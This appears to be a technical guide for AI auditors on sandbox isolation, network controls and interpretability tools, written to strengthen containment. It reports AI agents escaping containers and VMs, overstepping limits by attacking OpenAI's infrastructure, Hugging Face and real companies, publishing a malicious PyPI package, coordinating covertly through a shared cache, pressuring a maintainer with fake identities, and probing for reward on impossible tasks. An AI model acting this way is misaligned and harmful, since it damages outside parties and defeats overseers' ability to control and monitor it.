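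The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped its container would still be isolated from their real systems. They told the model that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness was present. It succeeded if it retrieved a secret string from a file in the surrounding virtual machine. Nobody monitored or interrupted the attempts.

In UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to escape, and two others checked the ratings. The large models had high success rates at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs. No model in the first round escaped from any scenario at levels 4 or 5. The paper estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced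 professional one to two hours.

Marchand and colleagues later added newer models and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The approximate rates below are based on the number of failed runs they published for these models, and assume that each model attempted each of the 18 scenarios five times.

| Model | Token limit | Runs that escaped | Failed runs in which the sandbox stopped responding |
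|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None reported |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% | 19 of 30 |
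| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% | 14 of 14 |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. Marchand and colleagues contrast this with 56% for Opus 4.5, which probably means that Opus 4.5 escaped at least once in 10 of the 18 scenarios, since it escaped in only 49% of its runs. Part of the progress comes from the higher token limit. In the first round, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens used.

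The public scenarios are now too easy to measure further progress in the strongest models, although UK AISI keeps a private set. Five failures in a single scenario are also weak evidence that a model can't escape it, because a model that escapes 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford far more than five attempts.

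Low scores can reflect reluctance as well as a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it reached the token limit in 92.3% of its failed runs, and it often refused partway through or asked for authorisation. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but reluctance could explain some of the gap between its scores and GPT-5's. An auditor shouldn't rely on that reluctance, particularly when testing a version without safety training.

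The benchmark shows that models can find and use known weaknesses planted for them. UK AISI reports that every successful escape in the first round used a previously disclosed flaw. The results don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a patched, well-configured and monitored container. But the models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, some of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. These unintended flaws are better evidence about real audits than the planted ones, because a security-conscious team introduced them without noticing.

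The crashes usually happened early in a run, when the model damaged its own sandbox during an attempted escape, and the researchers counted them as failures. When auditors run an ordinary capability test, a crash could make a strong model look weak. If several tests share the machine, a crash in one could also interrupt the others.

### How well virtual machines hold

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, as the minimum isolation, and to use a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary privileges. Their benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so its results don't measure how well it would withstand them.

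Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes a test by the security company Trail of Bits. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary full virtual machine on his Linux computer, and he counts three escapes. The first froze the host without giving the model control, but the other two worked. The second relied on known flaws that remained after he had installed his Linux distribution's updates. For the third, he rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, and the model found several zero-days.

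The test used only one computer. Dinaburg also started the agent on the host and let it send commands into the virtual machine, so the agent may have known more about the host than one confined from the start. Even so, the test shows that installing every available update doesn't make a full virtual machine a reliable barrier against a model of this kind.

Micro virtual machines give such a model less code to attack, but they can also fail. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that in Dinaburg's work, Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. Antipov writes in the Russian news report *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) that the cloud company Vercel confirmed a full escape from a virtual machine in October, a month after Firecracker had withstood a similar test. An auditor testing a model with strong hacking skills should assume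 that it might reach the host, and keep other clients' models and valuable credentials off that machine.

An agent can also learn a lot without escaping the sandbox. In one of UK AISI's tests, hardware identifiers and version strings visible inside the sandbox revealed which cloud provider and hardware the institute was using. A model could use this information to plan an attack or to work out that it is being tested. An open network connection can make it irrelevant how strong the virtual machine is, as Vercel acknowledges about its own Firecracker-based product.

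### Graphics processors and their drivers

A program uses a GPU through a driver, and much of the driver normally runs inside the kernel. A container with access to a GPU can therefore send requests to a large body of privileged code on the host. The alternative is passthrough, where the host gives the whole GPU to a virtual machine that runs the driver itself. This keeps attacks on the driver inside the virtual machine. But the GPU can read and write memory directly, so the host's hardware has to confine that access. The auditor also has to clear the GPU before anyone else uses it.

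On Hawk, neither gVisor nor the micro virtual machines can pass a GPU through, so METR's stricter isolation level does not allow tasks that need one unless the user makes an exception. With an exception, the part of the task that uses the GPU runs in an ordinary container, where an agent with administrator rights has six privileges that act on the host's kernel. METR advises users who run untrusted code this way to add other protections, such as cutting off the internet, having people approve the agent's actions, or using dedicated machines. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a similar compromise on a developer's laptop, which used a virtual machine for full isolation but containers for GPU work because passthrough was too cumbersome.

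Most auditors can avoid this problem because the model needs a GPU to produce its answers, but the commands it issues seldom need one. The auditor can keep the GPUs on the inference server and run the commands in a micro virtual machine without a GPU. The inference server still needs its own machine because it processes the supplier's files with access to the driver. Tests in which the agent itself has to train or run another model are harder to secure. The safest choice for these is a machine that holds nothing else and that the auditor wipes afterwards.

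### How UK AISI matches isolation to risk

UK AISI released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025 with three plugins. The first uses Docker containers and is the easiest to start with. The second, for larger or more complex tests, uses Kubernetes, which manages many containers across a group of machines. The third, for high-risk evaluations, uses Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. The institute has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the open-source sandboxes. Inspect now has other options, including commercial cloud sandboxes and Vagrant, a tool for managing virtual machines. The SandboxEscapeBench team wrote the Vagrant plugin.

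The accompanying protocol rates isolation separately for tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation is meant to stop the model from escaping onto the machine or damaging it, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. For instance, a test of web research may need an open network but no code execution. A test of finding software flaws may need powerful tools and strong host isolation, with no network access. The institute intends technical leads and the senior staff responsible for the risk to decide case by case. UK AISI's later Engineering Playbook keeps the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

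In 2025, the institute's main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. Auditors who chose Docker on that basis should reconsider, because models quickly got better at escaping from containers. Inspect's default Docker settings provide some protection by giving the container no network access and stopping it from writing to the host's folders, where a malicious agent could change the settings for later tests. But a custom configuration replaces the network setting, and Docker then allows outbound access unless the new file forbids it. Inspect also doesn't check whether Docker or the host has the latest security updates.

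METR's evaluation software, Hawk, has two isolation levels. At "standard", the default, commands usually run in an ordinary container. At "strict", they run without extra privileges, on gVisor or in a micro virtual machine, and can reach only the networks that the person running the evaluation has allowed. If Hawk cannot apply one of these controls, it does not start the test. This is a good rule for any auditor, because software that silently fell back to a weaker sandbox would create a false record of how the test ran.

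### The cost of stronger isolation

Stronger isolation can change the result of a test. In one type of micro virtual machine on Hawk, older 32-bit programs don't run, a browser's own sandbox fails, and a task cannot briefly use more memory than it requested. A model that fails for one of these reasons may look less capable than it is. Marchand and colleagues confirmed that every scenario was solvable by running a reference solution in it, and an auditor can do the same after changing the sandbox.

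Some of the delay comes from monitoring rather than from the virtual machine. In METR's most restricted Kata setting, which also uses micro virtual machines, each program waits until the system has recorded its start. On half a processor, a loop launched about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 without the wait. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared. The delay therefore matters most for tasks that launch many short programs in sequence, such as building software.

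The minimums below are a judgement based on this evidence, not a published standard. They allow gVisor for ordinary coding tasks, as METR's strict level does, although under the National Cyber Security Centre's advice those tasks would also need a virtual machine.

| Type of evaluation | Minimum isolation | Cost in speed | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions without tools | No sandbox, as long as nothing executes the answers | None | None |
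| Hosting a supplier's weights | A separate GPU machine with no valuable credentials, which only the main process can query | Time to set up and wipe the machine | Little, if the serving software matches normal use |
| Ordinary coding and tool use | gVisor or a micro virtual machine | Slower system calls, or a short delay at each start | Some programs don't run |
| Tasks that need a full desktop or another operating system | A patched full virtual machine with as few devices as possible | Slower starts and more memory | Little |
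| Tasks in which the agent needs a GPU | A container or virtual machine on a dedicated computer | Few tests in parallel, and a wipe after each supplier's model | Little |
| Cybersecurity tests | A container inside a micro virtual machine, on hosts used only for these tests | Fewer tests per host and frequent updates | Tasks that need unusual kernel features may fail |
| Escape tests, or hacking tests of a highly capable model without safeguards | The test sandbox inside a virtual machine, on separate hardware | Slow resets, especially after crashes | No contact with live outside systems |

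## Controlling network access and shared services

A sandboxed program's outbound access, meaning its ability to open connections to anything outside the sandbox, determines how many other people a failure can affect. If a hostile model file or a misbehaving agent has no outbound access, the auditor can destroy the machine and start again. Otherwise it can send stolen keys to a public website or break into a company unrelated to the audit, and the auditor can't undo that.

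Network controls can still work after an agent takes over its virtual machine. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through a service OpenAI had provided for agents to install software.

### How shared services reconnect a sandbox

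An agent that writes software usually has to install packages. An auditor who doesn't want to give the agent internet access for this can offer an internal substitute. A package mirror holds copies of public software libraries, a cache stores files that someone has already fetched, and a proxy fetches files on a program's behalf. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory, which does all three. Some of OpenAI's research workloads could also read web pages through a second service called WebCache.

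A mirror that fetches packages on demand needs an internet connection. This gives the sandbox an indirect route to the internet, limited only by the mirror's own restrictions. An agent can reach the internet through the mirror if it finds a server-side request forgery flaw, a common type of flaw that lets a client make a server send requests to places the server's owner never intended.

Shared services also connect sandboxes, because agents can pass messages through any storage that one can write to and another can read. METR found that OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. As the investigators understood it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

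A shared cache can spread tampered files too. One agent replaced a trusted container image (the packaged files a container starts from) in Artifactory's cache with its own version. Any workload that requested the trusted image could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran it.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads also used the same Artifactory login. This login let agents write files that others could read, so they did not need a software flaw to build their first message board. They later used the login as a starting point for getting administrator rights. A shared login makes it harder to tell which run did what, and the auditor cannot revoke it for one agent without cutting off the rest.

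Deleting each sandbox after its run leaves behind any data its agents stored in a shared service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in openly readable parts of the cache, and used it to regain administrator access.

### OpenAI's three alerts

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit specified software flaws. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages. The later technical report describes agents misusing that access for months beforehand.

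On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

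OpenAI's monitoring tools then raised three alerts:

| Alert | What set it off | What responders found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports inside the research environment | ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had gone down late on 4 July under heavy agent activity | An unauthorised user account, and plugins that could run commands | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
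| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym that day and had fully blocked it by 20 July |

The responders already knew about both the message board and the route into the network when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June. Apparently, this knowledge was not widely shared. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the message board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

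After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. But agents could still use Artifactory. They reached an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed, and then exploited more zero-days. Repairing the known flaws was not enough because the models could find new ones.

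The alert on 19 July was not about the attack on Hugging Face, which had taken place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the two only on 20 July, when Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI's responders had found. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over a host machine.

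METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators lacked data on a small part of the activity and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. By OpenAI's count in late July, the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four customer accounts on four other services during the attack.

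### The containment changes at OpenAI

On 20 July, OpenAI required micro virtual machines for all workloads in the affected environment and at first denied them any outbound access. It also blocked Artifactory there and later removed it. By 23 July, it had reported that all workloads using that family of internal research models had been shut down.

OpenAI also describes longer-term changes, some of them still under way when it published the report:

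- **Destinations.** Research workloads may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, although some can use a service that supplies cached web content.
- **Network boundaries.** Gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own boundaries.
- **Sandboxes.** High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster.
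- **Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that these workloads can still reach.
- **Detection.** The company is adding sensors on host machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and regular attacks on its own controls by AI models.
- **Response.** Monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

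OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The new rule on pausing may matter more than the monitors, because on 27 June an alert reached staff and they let the evaluation continue.

### An open connection at Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's July report describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but access was open and neither company knew.

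In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose domain had the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) adds that the model deleted records.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

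Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check that a fictional company name is not in use, but missed this domain because it was little known. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each incident involved a different scenario. Anthropic's account is more convincing because the matching name explains the four Opus 4.7 runs but not the other two. Irregular also says that the incident involved a few of its customers and that those customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying issue.

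Neither company noticed the incidents until Anthropic began its review on 23 July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either. In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), the US congressman told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The first search also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. The oldest had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude review. Anthropic found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

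Irregular gives two reasons why its logs are hard to monitor. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs are also full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out, which ordinary security tools flag as suspicious. This explains well why nobody spotted the wrong command among thousands of similar ones, but network traffic is easier to judge. In a test meant to be sealed, any connection to a public address shows that something is wrong.

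An alert based on traffic records also doesn't depend on how the model explains its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the behaviour as harming nobody. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

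### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents on the open internet can find one another without an internal package service.

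No agent tried to break out of the virtual machine or attack the institute's other systems. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff might have taken longer to notice an agent that used an ordinary connection.

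### Why the rates cannot be compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | Flaws in a shared package service | A misconfiguration left access open | The institute allowed it |
| Reported scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of them in the attack | Six runs in three incidents, later seven in four | 19 actions in 10 runs |
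| What led to discovery | An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | A search of old transcripts | An alert about traffic through Tor |
| Delay before discovery | 11 days after agents regained internet access | About three months for the oldest incident first reported, seven for the one found later | Up to three days |
| Time from discovery to stopping the tests | About five and a half hours | The same day | Within an hour |

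The institute's rate was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs), almost 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of about 0.004% (6 of 141,006 runs). This difference is very weak evidence of which organisation's tests were safer, because the rates cover different kinds of runs. The institute's rate covers a single evaluation in which internet access was always on. Anthropic's covers every run where the company thought Claude could have obtained access, including many where the model may never have had a reason to look beyond the test environment.

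The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted a run only if the model got into a real organisation's systems. The British institute also counted failed attempts, and most of its 19 actions would probably not have met Anthropic's standard. One might have, because a member of the public tested the malicious code in an isolated environment and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from the institute's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026).

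OpenAI has not published a comparable rate. METR says the company launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. These agents did not act independently, because each one that found the board made it easier for others to join. A rate per run would therefore not predict what a single isolated agent would do.

Comparing models within the British test is somewhat fairer. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44. Even within that test, some prompts were misconfigured and some agents reused what others had left behind.

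### The effect of unsolvable tasks

OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others [(93 ÷ 198) / (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47].

An agent that can finish its task as intended has little reason to look for another way. If the intended way doesn't exist, a persistent agent tries whatever else it can reach, which in OpenAI's sandboxes included Artifactory. METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat through Artifactory had usually received an impossible task by mistake, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. Agents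 probably work longest on tasks they cannot solve, whether or not those tasks are impossible, so some of the effect of impossible tasks may come from the extra time alone.

Flawed training tasks may teach a model to probe its environment. OpenAI reports that a model sometimes earned a reward for such probing when the expected tools were missing, and that the probing increased over one of the training runs behind the internal research model. Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' infrastructure. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. The experiment covered environments that allow cheating in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of impossible tasks.

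The British results show that fixing the tasks is not enough to keep agents in scope. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by leaving the intended scope. But in other runs, an agent acted out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

An auditor should therefore confirm that each task has a solution and run any doubtful ones without shared services. The auditor should still keep some unsolved tasks, because they can show whether a new model has overtaken the old ones. Giving the agent a way to end a run and report that it is stuck would also help. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in the January incident after it could not abort its task.

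### Operational failure or misalignment

The organisations involved agree that their test setups contributed to the incidents, but they differ on how much to blame the models.

Irregular puts the least blame on the models. It thinks they mistook a real domain for part of the exercise, and that the site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. It concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is reasonable for capabilities, but Irregular mainly discusses the matching company name and does not mention the PyPI package, where the model's conduct is much harder to explain as a mistake.

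Anthropic's position was initially close to Irregular's. On 30 July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, it blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

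Besides recklessness, Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, where a model reads evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

OpenAI describes its incident as misaligned behaviour caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It adds that its normal safeguards were off. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the software and instructions from its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than a hundredth of its previous level. But METR found that the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, so confusion about their instructions does not fully explain their behaviour.

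UK AISI has not settled on a single cause. It says its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering or limit how they used the internet. It also calls the agents' persistence and possible deception novel and more severe than it had expected. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. Willison, a software developer, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had open internet access and no safety filters.

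An open connection explains how the agents reached real people, but not why some models behaved worse than others in the same conditions. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Models may behave differently on the real internet, and in a related replication the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that operational mistakes alone explain the behaviour.

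The dispute matters less for containment, because an auditor controls the network but not the subject model's alignment. The audit may be partly meant to measure that alignment, so it would make little sense to rely on it to keep the audit safe.

### Providing what a test needs

Cutting off the network entirely can make a test less useful. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI still allows internet access, but now requires staff to justify it for each evaluation. The arrangements below reflect a judgement based on these incidents and are ordered from least to most access.

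| What the test needs | Arrangement | Remaining risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the sandbox | Block all outbound connections at two independent points | Someone misconfigures both | Little, if the task is self-contained |
| Known software packages | Install them before the run | A package is itself hostile | The agent cannot add others |
| Packages the agent chooses | A separate read-only mirror for each run, with no internet connection behind it | The agent takes over that one mirror | More storage and setup, and some packages will be missing |
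| Web pages | A saved copy of selected pages | The copy gives away an answer | Less realistic research |
| The live internet | Approved destinations only, with a live monitor that can end the run | Harm to outsiders before the monitor reacts | False alarms may interrupt valid runs |

Each run that needs a service login should have its own, with an expiry date, so that the auditor can trace and revoke it without affecting other runs. The auditor should destroy the service's stored data along with the sandbox.

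Before each batch of runs, the auditor should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, both directly and through every service the agent can use. A direct test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments, but not the unknown flaws in Artifactory. The auditor therefore also needs an alarm on any unexpected traffic leaving the shared services, and someone on duty with the authority to stop the test.

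## Running interpretability tools on an untrusted model

Interpretability tools let an auditor who has the weights, or hosted access to the model's internals, study the computation behind the model's answers as well as the answers. These tools create two risks. A malicious model artifact could compromise the auditor's machine through the tool, and a tool that works as intended can still lead the auditor to a false conclusion about the model.

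### What the tools do

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a vector of activations, *h*, often several thousand numbers long. Most tools begin by recording *h* at one or more layers while the model processes a prompt.

A probe is a small classifier that the auditor trains on these recordings. To look for dishonesty, for example, the auditor collects activations from honest and dishonest answers, then finds a vector *w* and a number *b* for which *w* · *h* + *b* tends to be positive in one group and negative in the other. This requires labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

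*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with most of the coefficients equal to zero.

Researchers call these directions features and name each one after the texts in which its coefficient is largest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

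Other tools alter the activations. In steering, the auditor adds a vector to *h* while the model is running and watches how the answer changes. The vector is often the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts.

Some newer tools describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method from Anthropic that uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training brings the rebuilt version *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

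FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this measure requires the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the models on summaries and then limiting how far they drift.

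### Risks to the auditor's machines

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in research on a model's internals, in which experimental code runs between the steps of the network's computation. On a single computer, this usually puts the tool and the model in the same process. Any custom code the supplier delivered with the model then has the same permissions as the auditor's analysis. It could read the auditor's credentials. It could also change the activations before the tool records them, which would falsify the result without affecting the model's answers. Safetensors weights running on an established library contain no code that could do either.

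Recorded activations take up a lot of space, so researchers often save them to disk and share them. PyTorch's usual save function writes a pickle, so hostile code that has already run on the analysis machine could alter the file to run code on the machine of whoever opens it next. Saving the activations as safetensors avoids this.

Many researchers work in notebooks, which combine text, code and results in one document. nteract's *Securing Notebooks* calls them dangerous because opening one can run arbitrary code. A flaw found in 2014 in the predecessor of Jupyter, a widely used notebook program, let a malicious website connect to a notebook on the user's computer and run code there. The developers fixed it, partly by checking where connections came from. Interpretability tools raise a related problem. They often colour the model's words by the strength of a feature and display the result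 as a small web page. If the tool doesn't neutralise markup in the model's text, the browser may treat part of that text as code. The auditor should display untrusted output as plain text.

There is no publicly known case of a model artifact attacking an interpretability tool. The concern comes from how these tools work and from flaws in related software. HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle Load on PyTorch Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (2024) reports that MLflow, a program for tracking and storing models, could run code from a malicious pickle file when loading a PyTorch model. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. An interpretability library that opens pickle files without restrictions would have the same weakness.

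A remote research service loads the model on someone else's machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, keeps large open-weight models running so that many researchers can experiment on them at once, using a library called nnsight. In the design published in 2024, nnsight converts each experiment into a graph of operations on the model and sends the server that graph as JSON, rather than the user's Python program. Users work with a copy of the model's parameters, so they can't permanently change the shared model, and they need the model provider's permission to use the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this design with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run arbitrary code. That makes it unsafe for Garçon users to share one running model, so each user needs a separate copy.

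These safeguards mainly protect NDIF and its users from other users, and do much less to protect an auditor from a supplier. If NDIF loaded a hostile artifact, the attack would reach NDIF's servers first and could then alter the measurements they return. nnsight also downloads a version of the model without its weights to the user's computer, so that computer may still have to process the supplier's configuration. An auditor should check whether the current release still works as the 2024 paper describes, because a service that accepts whole programs needs to isolate each user's code.

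When auditors work on their own hardware, the analysis machine needs the same protection as the inference server, and only numeric arrays and plain text should leave it.

### How a working tool can mislead

Research on older interpretability methods established that a model's maker can manipulate the explanations they produce. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a maker could build a discriminatory classifier for which two popular explanation methods gave harmless-looking reasons for its decisions. *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a maker could also manipulate feature visualizations, images meant to reveal what a part of a network responds to, so that they were unrelated to the network's normal processing.

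Interpretability tools can mislead auditors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations their tool produced contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text did not mention. The general theme was right more often than the details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but has no such text for checking a claim about what the model was planning. The study measured false claims only about the input.

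The method has another weakness when used on a hostile model, because both of its language models start as copies of the model under study. If that model has a backdoor, the copy that writes the explanations may have it too at the start, and an auditor can't assume that later training will remove it.

Most interpretability methods have also had little testing on strong models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the best models at the time scored far higher. The survey is more than two years old, but an auditor should still ask whether anyone has tested a method on a model similar in size to the one being audited.

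### Controls, interventions and independent methods

An auditor can quickly check a tool by running it on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the tool produces an equally convincing explanation, that explanation can't depend on anything the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image failed tests of this kind. For a probe, the auditor can retrain it on shuffled labels. A probe that fits shuffled labels almost as well as real ones may have just memorised its examples.

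Steering needs a control too, since any large disturbance to a model's activations might change its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, though its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had a smaller effect.

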